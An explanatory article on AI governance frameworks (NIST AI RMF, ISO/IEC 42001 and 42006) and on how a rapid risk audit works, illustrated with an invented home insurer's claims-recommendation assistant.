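# AI governance frameworks for deployed systems and how a rapid risk audit is conducted

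## What an AI risk audit is and when it is done

An AI risk audit checks whether an AI system, and the organisation that runs it, meet stated criteria for limiting harm. The auditors are independent of the people who built the system, and they base their findings on evidence such as test results, records, contracts and interviews. Organisations commission these audits before a launch, after a large change, or after something has gone wrong. A rapid audit has a fixed deadline, from a few hours to a few weeks. Its auditors start with the largest risks and record what they had no time to examine.

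AI auditing is a new form of an old practice. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) notes that the aerospace industry has audited how an aircraft's parts work together since the 1960s. The paper reviews 58 documents on AI audits that look past the model to the wider system, the oldest from 2019. Nearly two-thirds proposed a way of auditing instead of applying an existing one. Fewer than half used the word "auditor", and those that did mostly left out the auditor's position and qualifications. Only two had a standard or a certification among their outputs. The review covers research writing up to late 2024 and leaves out the ISO standards themselves, so it is a poor guide to what certification firms do. But its findings are a good reason to ask who checked what, and against which criteria, whenever a supplier calls a product "audited".

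### An invented insurer

This example and its numbers are invented. A home insurer receives 4,000 claims a month and wants to launch an AI assistant in ten working days. The assistant will read each claim and recommend that the claims department pay it, refer it to a specialist, or refuse it.

The assistant is built around a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text how to produce more. The insurer's engineers started with an open-weight model, one whose weights (the numbers it learned in training) anyone can download. They got it from a public model-sharing hub and fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on 60,000 of the insurer's past claims. When a new claim arrives, a scan reader from an outside vendor turns the forms and receipts into text, and the software finds the relevant pages in a store of policy documents. The model uses both to write a recommendation.

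Three auditors from the insurer's internal audit department have the ten days to examine all this, which gives them 30 person-days.

### Models, systems and the people responsible for them

People often use "model" and "system" interchangeably. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found the boundary between the two terms unclear in much of what they read. They propose defining a model as trained parameters and the architecture that uses them, and a system as one or more models, an interface for inputs and outputs, and the configuration that joins the parts. The EU AI Act makes the same distinction. According to one of its recitals, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system.

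For an audit, the people and procedures around the software belong in the system too, because they decide what happens to an output. The insurer's assistant then breaks down like this:

| Part | Origin | Model, or another part of the system |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Public hub, then fine-tuned by the insurer | Model |
| Scan reader | Vendor | Another part, with a model of its own inside |
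| Store of policy documents | Insurer | Another part: it holds data, not trained parameters |
| Standing instructions to the model (the system prompt) | Insurer's engineers | Another part |
| Claims handlers, their screens and their review rules | Insurer | Another part |

Most checking stops at the model. Davis and colleagues cite a count in which more than 57% of measures for responsible AI targeted the model and 3% targeted the full system. They also criticise an audit of software for classifying skin cancers that claimed to cover whole systems but reported only model-level figures. Faults between the parts of a system can do just as much damage. Suppose the vendor's scan reader drops a decimal point from a repair bill. The model correctly applies the policy limit to the wrong figure and recommends refusing the claim. Testing the model on clean text would not reveal this fault. The rule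 in aerospace is to test at the level where the fault occurs, which here means testing the whole system.

Some failures involve no wrong output. Belo, an Argentine financial technology company, lost access to Anthropic's Claude models without warning, which disrupted service for more than 60 accounts. Davis and colleagues use the case to show that a company can learn little about its dependence on a model's supplier by examining the model's behaviour.

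Responsibility is similarly split between the provider, which develops a system or puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it in its own work. The legal definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page are a little wider. A provider under the Act may have someone else develop the system, as long as it then places the system on the market or puts it into service under its own name. "Putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use. Under those definitions, the insurer is both provider and deployer of its assistant. The scan reader's vendor and the publisher of the open-weight model are also providers.

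Because this insurer did the fine-tuning and assembled the parts itself, it has no seller to ask for test records for the finished assistant. The three auditors will find such records only if the insurer's own staff tested the result.

### Measuring, judging, checking and certifying

An evaluation measures how a system performs, not whether that performance is acceptable. The auditors might run 500 old claims through the assistant and find that it wrongly recommends refusal in ten of them, or 2%.

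A risk assessment is a judgement about how likely a harm is and how severe it would be, the same two factors the Act uses to define risk. To assess the risk behind the 2%, someone has to consider how many claims pass through the assistant, who the wrongly refused customers are, and how losing the money affects them.

An audit compares evidence with criteria. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the two international standards bodies' vocabulary for this kind of work, defines an audit as a process of obtaining relevant information about something and evaluating it objectively to determine how far it fulfils specified requirements. The requirements have to exist before the audit starts, and if they are weak, even a flawless audit can be nearly worthless. For example, the assistant fails if the insurer's rule is "no more than 1% wrongful refusals", but passes on the same evidence if the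 rule is "someone must measure wrongful refusals before launch and record the result".

Certification is a formal statement by an outside body that requirements are met. ISO/IEC calls such a statement a "declaration" when a company issues it about itself. Neither carries a legal guarantee by itself. A certificate for how an organisation manages AI does not cover any particular system, so a certified insurer can still launch a bad AI assistant.

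Authors use "audit" and related terms differently, which causes much confusion. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use "assessment" as the umbrella term for evaluation and verification, which means confirming that a specific claim is true. They treat an audit as one systematic kind of assessment. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) associate "audit" with post-deployment checks that focus on outcomes and look for violations. They prefer "assurance" for work that continues through a system's life and also examines how the organisation built it. The ISO/IEC definition does not limit an audit's timing or subject in this way, so under it a pre-launch check of both process and results counts as an audit.

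### Where the criteria come from

Auditors can draw their criteria from a voluntary framework, a standard, a law, or the organisation's own policies. A governance framework is a set of duties, processes and controls for managing the risks of AI. A control is any measure meant to lower a risk, such as a human review step or an access limit. The main example of a governance framework is the *AI Risk Management Framework*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is now revising. It is voluntary, so organisations can adopt as much of it as they like and are not fined for ignoring it.

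A certifiable standard sets requirements firm enough for an outside body to examine an organisation and attest that it meets them. ISO/IEC 42001, which covers managing AI within an organisation, is one example. Many other standards are not certifiable, including ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), which offers advice on planning and conducting audits. The certification firm ERM CVS describes it as guidance rather than something to certify against.

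A law applies whether or not the organisation has agreed to it. A voluntary framework can also become binding on a supplier if a customer writes it into a contract. The auditors therefore need to establish early which documents bind the insurer and which are only voluntary.

### Who does the auditing

Auditors may work for the organisation under audit, for its customer, or for neither. ISO/IEC call these first-party, second-party and third-party audits. The category depends on who controls the audit and what interest the auditor has, not on who employs the auditor. A consultant who performs an internal audit on behalf of an insurer and under its control is still doing first-party work. A third party must be independent of the provider and have no interest as a user.

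The insurer's three auditors are first-party auditors when they audit the assistant. When they audit the vendor's scan reader, they are second-party auditors, because the insurer is the vendor's customer. Neither task makes them third-party auditors in this sense, but Kim and colleagues use "third-party" more broadly, for anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, which includes the insurer's own audit department.

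Internal auditors can still be usefully independent. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes an internal audit function that reports directly to the board, so the managers whose work it examines do not control its findings. The function is also designed to have unrestricted access to internal information. Outside auditors have fewer conflicts of interest, but they may never see the data or records they need. Access matters a lot in a ten-day audit because an outside firm could spend several of those days negotiating a confidentiality agreement.

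Organisations' reluctance is another obstacle to outside review. Kim and colleagues interviewed six experts, one of whom could not "fathom" any organisation they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance. The interviewees were few and came from the researchers' own contacts and referrals, so the interviews cannot show how common that attitude is. But the comment suggests that many pre-launch audits will be internal, and that readers of their reports should ask whom the auditors answer to.

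### Risk before and after controls

Inherent risk is the risk before any controls apply. Residual risk is what remains once they do. If the assistant wrongly recommends refusal for 2% of claims, then at 4,000 claims a month it produces 80 wrongful refusals. That is the inherent figure, the one the insurer would face if it acted on every recommendation unread. Now suppose that a claims handler reviews each recommended refusal and catches three in four of the mistakes:

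80 × (1 − 0.75) = 20 wrongful refusals a month.

The residual figure depends on the assumption that handlers catch 0.75 of the model's mistakes. If tired handlers approve most of what they see and catch only one mistake in four, 60 wrongful refusals get through each month instead of 20, even though the model has not changed. Listing "human review" as a control does not show that it works, and an auditor should give it no more credit than the evidence supports. Some controls, such as a quick appeal with prompt repayment, reduce the harm each error does but not the number of errors.

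Whether 20 a month is acceptable depends on the insurer's risk tolerance, the amount of risk it has decided to accept. It is much better to set the tolerance before measuring, because afterward there is a strong temptation to choose one that matches the result.

A model has no single level of risk, because the same error rate can cause different harm in different uses. Suppose the insurer used its fine-tuned model only to sort incoming letters between departments, again with 2% errors. Eighty letters in every 4,000 would go to the wrong desk and arrive a day late. In the claims assistant, an error of the same frequency can leave a family unable to repair its roof. The model's weights would be the same in both uses, and quite possibly its test scores too, so a good safety score on its download page is little evidence about the risk of using it to refuse claims. Because risk depends on use,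 the NIST framework has profiles that adapt it to a particular setting and risk tolerance, and the EU definitions include a system's "intended purpose", with its specific context and conditions of use.

### When audits happen, and why they are short

The audit before launch has the most influence, since the insurer can still delay or restrict the assistant. Kim and colleagues would start much earlier, when the system is only an idea. In one of their two trial cases, a large company had built a tool for tagging business documents without properly consulting its intended users. A designer on the project described "building something that no one was asking for", and the company never deployed it. The researchers argue that a review at the outset would have reduced the cost of the failure. Two retrospective cases are weak evidence for a general rule about timing, but auditors who arrive ten days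 before launch have clearly come too late to ask whether the insurer should have built the assistant at all.

A major change to the system calls for a new audit. The Act defines a "substantial modification" as a change that the provider's initial conformity assessment did not foresee and that either affects compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alters the system's intended purpose. For example, the insurer might replace the base model or extend the assistant from home to car insurance. After an incident, the auditors have the narrower task of establishing what happened, how many claims it affected, and which control should have caught it. In the European Commission's text, "serious incidents" include serious harm to health or property and breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights.

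Audit findings also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues, writing about the companies that develop the most capable models, warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as developers adjust the model or its surrounding software and users change their behaviour. They want every finding to include its assumptions and to lapse when those assumptions fail. Gomez and colleagues expect findings about a model's behaviour to go out of date fastest and findings about governance slowest. The insurer is somewhat better placed than a company that rents a model over the internet, because its engineers hold their own copy of the weights and nobody else can alter it, but the vendor's scan reader may change overnight.

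There are sometimes good reasons to audit quickly. Gomez and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that major frontier models appear roughly every 110 days, so a developer could easily replace a model before a six-month audit of it ends. They therefore include rapid, ad hoc reviews among the options for an internal audit department, alongside annual, quarterly and continuous auditing. Often, however, the deadline is short because managers set the launch date before they called the auditors. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams at AI developers to narrow their scope or sign off early to meet a release date. Insurers probably face similar pressure.

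Thirty person-days is not enough time for the auditors to check everything. Reading each of the 60,000 training claims for one minute would take 1,000 hours, or 125 eight-hour days, before they had looked at the model, the policy store, the scan reader or the claims handlers.

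## The NIST AI Risk Management Framework

The insurer's auditors need criteria before they can start, and NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is one of the best-known sources. Congress called for the framework in a 2020 law, and NIST spent 18 months writing it with more than 240 organisations from industry, universities, civil society and government. It is meant for organisations of any size in any sector.

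Because the framework is so broad, it sets no pass mark, and NIST leaves each organisation to decide how much risk it will accept. The framework gives auditors a list of 72 outcomes, each describing something that a careful organisation would have done or put in place.

### Four functions and 72 outcomes

NIST calls this list the Core. It has four parts, or functions, which NIST divides into categories and then into subcategories, the individual outcomes.

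| Function | Categories | Subcategories | What the organisation does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | 6 | 19 | Sets policies, assigns responsibility, trains staff and plans for trouble with suppliers |
| Map | 5 | 18 | Describes the system, its setting, the people it affects and the harm it could do |
| Measure | 4 | 22 | Tests for those risks and tracks them over time |
| Manage | 4 | 13 | Decides whether to launch, treats the risks and responds to incidents |
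| Total | 19 | 72 | |

Govern concerns the whole organisation, while the other functions mostly concern a particular system. Govern 1.6, for instance, calls for a way to keep an inventory of the organisation's AI systems. Govern 6.2 calls for contingency plans for failures in high-risk systems from outside suppliers. Belo could have used such a plan when it lost access to Claude.

Once some governance exists, an organisation can carry out the functions in any order. NIST expects most organisations to begin with Map. They should then know enough to make a first decision about whether to build or launch the system. They return to Map when the system or its surroundings change.

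The three auditors will have to choose among the 72 subcategories, because 30 person-days spread evenly would give each one three hours and twenty minutes. They could divide the time better by following Measure 1.1, which calls for starting with the most significant risks and documenting those that will not or cannot be measured. A rapid audit uses nearly the same method.

### The seven characteristics of trustworthy AI

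Much of the testing under Measure concerns what NIST calls the characteristics of trustworthy AI. For the claims assistant they come to roughly this:

- **Valid and reliable:** it reads claims and applies policies correctly, and keeps doing so.
- **Safe:** it does not endanger people's lives, health or property, or the environment.
- **Secure and resilient:** it resists attacks and recovers from failures.
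- **Accountable and transparent:** people can find out what it did and who answers for it.
- **Explainable and interpretable:** people can learn how it works and what a particular recommendation means.
- **Privacy-enhanced:** it protects the personal details in claims.
- **Fair, with harmful bias managed:** it does not treat some groups of customers unjustly.

NIST treats validity and reliability as the base for the other characteristics, because a system that misjudges claims is not trustworthy, however well it protects the data in them. The characteristics can also conflict. For example, stripping addresses from the 60,000 training claims would protect customers' privacy, but it might make the model worse at judging storm damage. NIST expects the organisation to make such choices openly and justify them, but provides no formula for making them.

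NIST's fairness guidance covers more than unbalanced data. It distinguishes systemic, statistical and human-cognitive bias, and notes that each can arise without intent to discriminate. The insurer could easily have all three. Its old claims may reflect years of harsh treatment of certain neighbourhoods, and may include too few mobile homes for the model to learn from. A handler may also trust a recommendation simply because a computer produced it.

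### Profiles and the Playbook

The framework has several kinds of profile. A use-case profile might cover hiring, while a cross-sectoral profile covers something many industries share, such as the use of language models. An organisation can also write a current profile of how it manages AI risk and a target profile of how it wants to manage it, then plan how to close the gap. The insurer's current profile might record that handlers review every recommended refusal. Its target profile would add that someone measures how many mistakes the handlers catch. NIST prescribes no template, so two companies' profiles may differ greatly.

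The Playbook is a companion to the Core that lists suggested actions for each subcategory and questions for the organisation to answer in its records. It is also voluntary, and NIST describes it as "neither a checklist nor set of steps". It is often more useful to an auditor than the framework itself because it gives a better idea of what evidence to request.

### Following wrongful refusals through the framework

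One risk is that the assistant recommends refusing a valid claim and the insurer refuses it. The tolerance and review results below are invented, like the rest of the example.

The work under Govern should be done before the auditors arrive. Govern 2.3 makes executives responsible for decisions about AI risk, so there should be a signed document naming the person who can approve or stop the launch. Govern 3.2 covers the division of work between people and AI. The record for this is a written rule that a handler must read the claim before confirming a refusal and may overrule the assistant.

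Map 1.5 covers risk tolerance. Suppose the insurer's risk committee set a limit of 20 wrongful refusals a month, or 0.5% of claims, and recorded it in its minutes before any testing. NIST's *Map*, the Playbook page for this function, suggests setting a maximum level of risk above which the organisation will not launch the system, or will withdraw it early. It also recommends keeping launch decisions independent of anyone's financial interest in the outcome. A claims director whose bonus depends on faster processing is therefore a poor choice to set the limit.

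Under Map 3.2 the insurer examines the financial and other harm that errors could cause. It records this in a short note on who could suffer, how and when, such as a family that spends the winter under a leaking roof. The Playbook also includes a question on whether the organisation has documented how machine errors may differ from human ones. Here the difference could be large, because handlers' mistakes tend to be scattered, while a scan reader that drops decimal points could get every repair bill in a certain format wrong. Under Map 5.1 the insurer would then enter the likelihood and size of the harm in its risk register.

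The three auditors can now test the system. They are eligible under Measure 1.3, which allows internal experts to make regular assessments if they were not the system's front-line developers. Measure 2.3 calls for conditions similar to real use, which means testing scanned forms as well as clean text. Suppose the auditors find ten errors in 500 old claims, as in the earlier example, or 80 a month. NIST also calls for measures of uncertainty. Ten errors in 500 are compatible with a true rate from about 1.1% to 3.6%, or 44 to 146 errors a month. The record should contain that range, the test claims and the method.

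Measure 1.2 covers whether existing controls work. The auditors put 40 long-settled claims with wrong refusal recommendations into the handlers' ordinary queue. Handlers catch 24 of them, or 60%, well short of the 75% that managers had assumed:

80 × (1 − 0.60) = 32 wrongful refusals a month.

Under Measure 2.6, the remaining risk must not exceed the tolerance. Thirty-two is more than 20, so the test report should record a failure.

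Manage 1.3 lists four possible responses to a risk, which are mitigating, transferring, avoiding or accepting it. The insurer could mitigate the risk with a second review of every refusal. If second reviewers also caught 60% of the wrongful refusals that reached them, about 13 a month would remain. This assumes they judge each claim independently, but they may check less carefully if they know a colleague has already approved the refusal. Avoiding the risk would mean launching an assistant that can recommend only payment or referral. Buying insurance against lawsuits would transfer some of the cost but would not get claimants' roofs repaired.

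Managers may prefer to accept the 32. They would have a reasonable argument if handlers working without the assistant now wrongly refuse 50 valid claims a month. NIST recommends comparing AI with a human baseline, but the committee should have considered that baseline when it set the limit. If it raises the limit after seeing the test results, the dates in the file will show that it did so.

Whatever the insurer chooses, Manage 1.1 calls for it to decide whether to proceed, and Manage 1.4 calls for it to record the risk that remains. Manage 2.4 requires a way to switch the system off and a person responsible for doing so. The monitoring plan under Manage 4.1 should let customers appeal and let handlers override the assistant. Under Measure 3.3, the insurer uses the results of appeals to update its error figures. Manage 4.3 covers telling the people affected about mistakes. For this risk,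 that could be a copy of the letter that will go to customers who were wrongly refused.

### The Generative AI Profile

NIST finished the framework just as language models were coming into wide use. On July 26, 2024, it added the Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1) for systems that produce text, images or other content. The profile covers only risks that these systems create or make worse.

The profile has 12 of these. Several concern harmful output: information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; dangerous, violent or hateful content; obscene, degrading or abusive content; and threats to information integrity, such as large-scale disinformation. Environmental impacts and intellectual property are also on the list. The other six matter more to the insurer's auditors:

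- confabulation, NIST's term for false content that a model presents confidently;
- data privacy;
- harmful bias and homogenisation, meaning outputs that become too uniform;
- human-AI configuration, which includes people trusting a system too much;
- information security;
- value chain and component integration, meaning problems that enter through other companies' models, data or software.

The profile attaches suggested actions to the framework's subcategories. One action under Measure 2.5 is to check the sources a system cites, both before and after launch. If the assistant cites a policy clause to justify a refusal, a tester checks whether the clause is in the policy and supports the refusal.

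The profile is more than two years old, but organisations still use it, and much of it applies as well to the insurer's assistant as it did to the chatbots of 2024. NIST said in the profile, which Open Casebook's *Risk Assessment and Mitigation in AI Compliance* reprints, that later revisions would add more risks and actions. The profile's age would matter more if the assistant were an agent that paid or refused claims by itself, because NIST wrote it before such agents were widely used.

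### The revision and the "SI" draft

NIST always intended to update the framework and planned a formal review by 2028, but the White House asked for changes sooner. Its AI Action Plan of July 23, 2025, cited in a notice above NIST's *Executive Summary*, includes an instruction for the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

In version 1.0, this instruction applies most directly to Govern 3, which covers workforce diversity and inclusion, and to Map 1.2, which calls for demographically diverse teams. Its effect on the fairness characteristic is harder to predict, since testing for harmful bias differs from choosing a diverse team. Changing a voluntary framework does not change discrimination law, so the insurer would still need to know whether its assistant refuses valid claims more often in some neighbourhoods than in others.

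NIST has also been planning a profile for critical infrastructure. In April 2026, *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) set out the profile's aims and invited suggestions from operators. Its examples include plant-monitoring systems, agents that respond to cyberattacks, and autonomous robots with fail-safe controllers. It emphasises predictable behaviour and systems that "degrade gracefully", losing performance in a controlled way when conditions turn bad. The note describes guidance NIST intends to write, so auditors cannot yet use it as criteria.

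In a notice of December 9, 2026, NIST (2026) asked for public comment on a draft successor to the whole framework, called the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", a term that US agencies have begun to use for AI in general, rather than only for machines far more capable than people. NIST's topic page for AI is now titled *Super intelligence* (2017), although the description of its main picture still refers to "areas of AI". The national bank regulator, the OCC (2026), applies "Super Intelligence" to everyday uses in banks such as fraud detection and customer service, which are comparable to an insurer's claims assistant.

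The four functions seem likely to remain, since the diagram with NIST's notice still shows Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. But under its numbering policy, NIST changes the first digit of the version number only for a major revision, so auditors should not assume that the 72 subcategories will keep their wording or numbers.

Version 1.0 remains the current edition until NIST issues a final replacement. NIST will update the Playbook only after revising the framework, so for now the Playbook's suggested actions still match the 2023 text. The insurer should be audited against the edition named in its own policies and contracts. Because "the NIST framework" is no longer specific enough, the auditors should write "AI RMF 1.0" in their criteria.

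### Is the framework too general to audit?

Critics often complain that the framework is too vague to audit against. In *AI Security Compliance and Risk Assessment Framework for Large Language Model Systems*, a master's thesis at the University of Washington, Bhaladhare (2026) argues that neither the NIST framework nor ISO/IEC 42001 supplies the specific, testable controls an auditor needs. Experts have to fill the gap with their own judgement, which is expensive and varies between assessors.

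The wording of the subcategories largely supports this. Under Measure 2.11, the organisation evaluates fairness and bias and documents the results. An assistant that wrongly refused twice as many claims in one district as in another would satisfy this subcategory, provided someone had measured and documented the difference. The subcategories on security, privacy and environmental impact have the same weakness. Measure 2.6 is firmer because the organisation compares the remaining risk with its risk tolerance. Even there, the auditors could record a failure only because the insurer had set a numerical tolerance.

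NIST says that the actions in the Core "do not constitute a checklist" and that organisations should choose what suits their needs and resources. This is reasonable for thresholds, because any number NIST fixed for everyone would be wrong for most organisations. A limit of 20 errors a month, for example, may be sensible for refused claims but far too strict for misrouted letters.

Because of this same flexibility, a supplier's claim that it "follows the NIST AI RMF" is nearly meaningless. A company that has adopted five subcategories can say so as truthfully as one that has adopted all 72. If the scan reader's vendor makes this claim, the auditors should ask which subcategories it has adopted and what records it has for each.

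A second complaint is that nobody has shown that the framework reduces harm, and the point about checklists does not answer it. In 2023 NIST left evaluation of the framework's effectiveness, including ways to measure improvements in trustworthiness, to its future work. There still appears to be no good comparison of harm at organisations that use the framework and at similar ones that do not. Such a study would be hard to do well because careful companies are probably more likely to adopt the framework, and a company that starts counting its wrongful refusals will seem to have more of them.

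For now, the case for the framework rests on reasoning. An insurer that never tests its handlers cannot know whether they catch 75% of the assistant's mistakes or 60%, and Measure 1.2 gives it a reason to find out. This is a good argument for testing, but the insurer could run the same test under another framework or none.

### A library of 30 testable controls

Bhaladhare tried to reduce the vagueness by turning NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and two other documents into 30 controls in six areas of risk. Each control is a question to be answered with evidence. An assessor scores the answer from 0 to 5, on a scale based on the kinds of evidence in NIST's guide to assessing security controls. Fixed rules choose and rank the controls for each type of system. A language model then reads the organisation's documents and proposes scores, which a person can override.

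The controls also cover the ten risks on a 2025 list for language-model systems from OWASP, a non-profit organisation that works on software security. Bhaladhare found that three of the ten had no subcategory of their own in the NIST framework:

- system prompt leakage, where a user gets the system to reveal its standing instructions;
- vector and embedding weaknesses, which are flaws in the numerical indexes that many systems use to search documents;
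- unbounded consumption, where someone drives up a system's computing use until it becomes slow or very expensive.

For each of these, Bhaladhare combined two existing subcategories into a new control. The gap matters to the insurer because its assistant has both a system prompt and a searchable store of policy documents, and auditors who worked only from the 72 outcomes could easily overlook how an attacker might exploit them.

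Bhaladhare designed three fictional deployments to represent low, moderate and high maturity, and tested the method on their documents. The HR assistant scored 23%, the helpdesk assistant 33% and the bank's assistant 71%. The method ranked the three correctly, but any useful method would have done the same.

Two people independently checked all 90 scores, 30 for each deployment. The language model matched their consensus on 81.1% of the controls. The two people agreed with each other on 72.2% and differed on the other 25. So even with specific questions, a common scale and the same documents, the result depended quite a lot on who did the scoring. Measuring how much the controls helped would require assessors to score the same evidence using NIST's original wording.

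The scores also measure the evidence for an organisation's controls, not the harm to its customers. The insurer might score respectably for its written review rule while its handlers kept missing 40% of the wrongful refusals, unless its evidence included a test like the one with the 40 old claims.

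## ISO/IEC 42001 and how organisations are certified against it

An outside body can certify an organisation against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI that ISO and IEC published in December 2023. NIST does not certify organisations against its own AI framework. Both are voluntary, but an organisation must meet every requirement in the main clauses of ISO/IEC 42001 to get a certificate.

### A standard for organisations

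ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities, procedures and records that an organisation uses to pursue an aim and check its progress. ISO 9001 covers management systems for quality, and ISO/IEC 27001 covers them for information security. A bakery can earn an ISO 9001 certificate without the certification firm tasting its bread, as long as it has a sound way of deciding what good bread is and dealing with bad loaves.

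*Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness* (Sartoretto, 2025) contrasts assessing a single AI tool with ISO/IEC 42001's requirements for policies, roles and risk controls. ANAB, a US body that accredits certifiers, says on its *ISO/IEC 42001* page that the design of the management system depends on the organisation's size, needs and role. A small software firm and a large bank can therefore both hold the certificate while managing AI in very different ways.

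Certifying a way of working instead of a model has a practical advantage, because a certificate usually runs for three years and the insurer might replace its language model several times in that period. Test results for the first model would soon be nearly useless, but a procedure for testing each new model before launch would still apply.

### Clauses 4 to 10

The first three clauses contain the standard's scope, references and definitions. The requirements are in the other seven. For the insurer, they come to roughly this:

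- Clause 4, context: it works out which laws, customers and other outside factors matter, and sets the boundaries of the management system.
- Clause 5, leadership: senior managers adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities.
- Clause 6, planning: it sets objectives and decides how it will assess risks, treat them and assess effects on people.
- Clause 7, support: it provides money, skilled staff, communication and properly kept documents.
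- Clause 8, operation: it carries out the assessments and treatments it planned.
- Clause 9, performance evaluation: it monitors the results, audits itself and has senior managers review the findings.
- Clause 10, improvement: it corrects failures and deals with their causes.

Clauses 6 and 8 both have a heading for risk assessment. Under clause 6 the insurer designs its method, and under clause 8 it uses the method on real systems. A company can have an excellent written method and still not have completed an assessment of the system it is about to launch, so a rapid auditor should ask for both the method and the completed assessment.

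### Risk, impact and the choice of controls

For the risk assessment, the insurer first needs criteria that separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones, such as its limit of 20 wrongful refusals a month. It then identifies what could go wrong, estimates the likelihood and consequences, and compares the result with the limit, which the assistant exceeds.

Risk treatment means deciding what to do about a risk, such as adding a second review of every refusal. An authorised manager must approve the treatment plan and accept the remaining risk.

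The impact assessment covers what the system could do to individuals, groups and society, which matters because harm to customers may cost the company very little. If most wrongly refused customers never appeal, a risk register that counts only the insurer's losses could rate wrongful refusals as a minor problem. An impact assessment counts the harm to a family left with a leaking roof, even if the insurer loses nothing. The insurer must then take the results into account in its risk assessment.

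Two other standards help with this work, but organisations cannot be certified against either. ISO/IEC 23894 adapts ISO's general risk management guidance to AI. ISO/IEC 42005 covers when and how to carry out an impact assessment and what to record.

Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 lists 38 controls under nine objectives:

| Subject | Controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Policies | 3 | A written AI policy with regular reviews |
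| Internal organisation | 2 | A way for staff to report concerns |
| Resources | 5 | Records of the data, tools and people a system needs |
| Impact assessment | 4 | An assessment of effects on individuals and groups |
| System life cycle | 9 | Testing, monitoring and event logs |
| Data | 5 | Records of where training data came from |
| Information for others | 4 | Instructions for users and notices about incidents |
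| Use of AI systems | 3 | A definition of the system's intended use |
| Suppliers and customers | 3 | An agreed division of responsibilities with a vendor |
| Total | 38 | |

An organisation seeking ISO/IEC 42001 certification decides which controls its risks call for, then compares its choice with the 38 controls in Annex A to make sure it has not missed any. It can leave out a control if it has a good reason, and it can add controls of its own. *ISO 42001* (Sigman, 2025), by a manager at the certification firm Schellman, is therefore slightly too strict when it lists compliance with the 38 controls as a requirement for certification.

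An organisation lists the controls it has chosen in a statement of applicability, with reasons for including or excluding each one. A company that only rents a chatbot may have good grounds for excluding some of the development controls. But if an insurer downloads a ready-made model and then trains it on 60,000 claims, having downloaded the model is a poor reason to exclude the control on data provenance. An auditor can read through the statement's 38 entries quickly, and the exclusions are a good place to start.

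### From internal audit to certificate

Suppose the insurer obtained a certificate last year for two older AI systems, one that flags possible fraud and a chatbot that answers questions on the insurer's website.

The insurer began with an internal audit, which clause 9 requires, and senior managers reviewed the results. Sigman treats completing an internal audit and dealing with the problems it finds as a sign that an organisation is ready for the external audit. The insurer then applied to a certification firm. It had to state the scope it wanted, any relevant outsourced processes, and whether a consultant had helped build its management system.

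The rules described below come mainly from ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for firms that certify management systems. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report*, a checklist from the Indian board that accredits these firms, reproduces many of them.

Stage 1 is mostly a document review and typically takes one or two days, according to Sigman. The certifier's auditors read the AI policy, the risk method and the statement of applicability to check that the management system's design is sound and the client is ready to continue. They must warn the client about anything that could count as a failure later. If they found no impact assessment for the chatbot, for example, the insurer could write one before stage 2, or the certifier could postpone that stage.

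In stage 2, the auditors check whether people do what the documents describe. Sigman says this takes one to three weeks, depending on the scope. The auditors interview staff, watch them work and sample records. If the insurer requires investigators to write down a reason before accepting a fraud flag, and the auditors find no reason in six of 25 files, that is a nonconformity, a failure to meet a requirement. The auditors must record which requirement was breached and the evidence for it, but they may not suggest the cause or the solution.

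A major nonconformity is one that affects whether the management system can achieve its intended results. The certifier must verify that the client has corrected it before granting the certificate. If the certifier cannot verify the correction within six months of the end of stage 2, it must carry out another stage 2 before recommending certification. For a minor nonconformity, the certifier only needs to accept the client's plan for correcting it. The people who make the final certification decision must not be the ones who did the audit.

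After granting certification, the certifier returns for a surveillance audit at least once every calendar year, with the first visit no more than 12 months after the decision. These shorter audits cover complaints, changes, internal audits, whether the client has fixed earlier problems, and a sample of the Annex A controls. A full renewal audit takes place in the third year, before the certificate expires.

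This is too slow for the claims assistant, because a three-week stage 2 alone would take longer than the ten working days before launch. The insurer could ask the certifier to extend the existing certificate to the assistant, perhaps at the next surveillance audit, but by then the assistant may have been handling claims for months.

### What ISO/IEC 42006 requires of certifiers

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements for firms that certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001 (ISO, 2025). Many of these requirements deal with conflicts of interest. A certifier may not sell its certification clients consulting on risk management or on management systems for AI, information security or data protection. It also may not recommend specific solutions or carry out its clients' internal audits, even if the audits are called "inspections" or "assessments". It may teach public courses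 if the content is generic.

These restrictions are sensible because a firm that had been paid to design the insurer's risk method would find it awkward to report a year later that the method did not work. However, a conflict of interest remains because the client still chooses the certifier and pays for the audit. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires certifiers to manage this financial pressure, but compliance with that requirement is harder to check than compliance with a ban.

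The standard also sets competence requirements for auditors. According to NABCB, each auditor needs at least four years of full-time practical experience in information technology or data protection, including at least one year related to AI systems. They also need 24 hours of relevant training and recent experience of auditing management systems. Many of the proposals that Davis and colleagues reviewed set no such requirements. But an auditor with only one year of AI-related work could easily spot a missing test report and still be unable to judge whether a test was any good. The audit team as a whole must know about machine learning, and it can bring in technical experts.

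Rules on audit time are another safeguard. ISO's contents list for the standard includes a binding annex on the subject, and the team may allocate the required time but not reduce the total. Before the audit, the certifier must ask whether the client will withhold anything confidential, such as source code or raw data. If the certifier cannot do an adequate audit without it, the audit has to wait until the client grants access.

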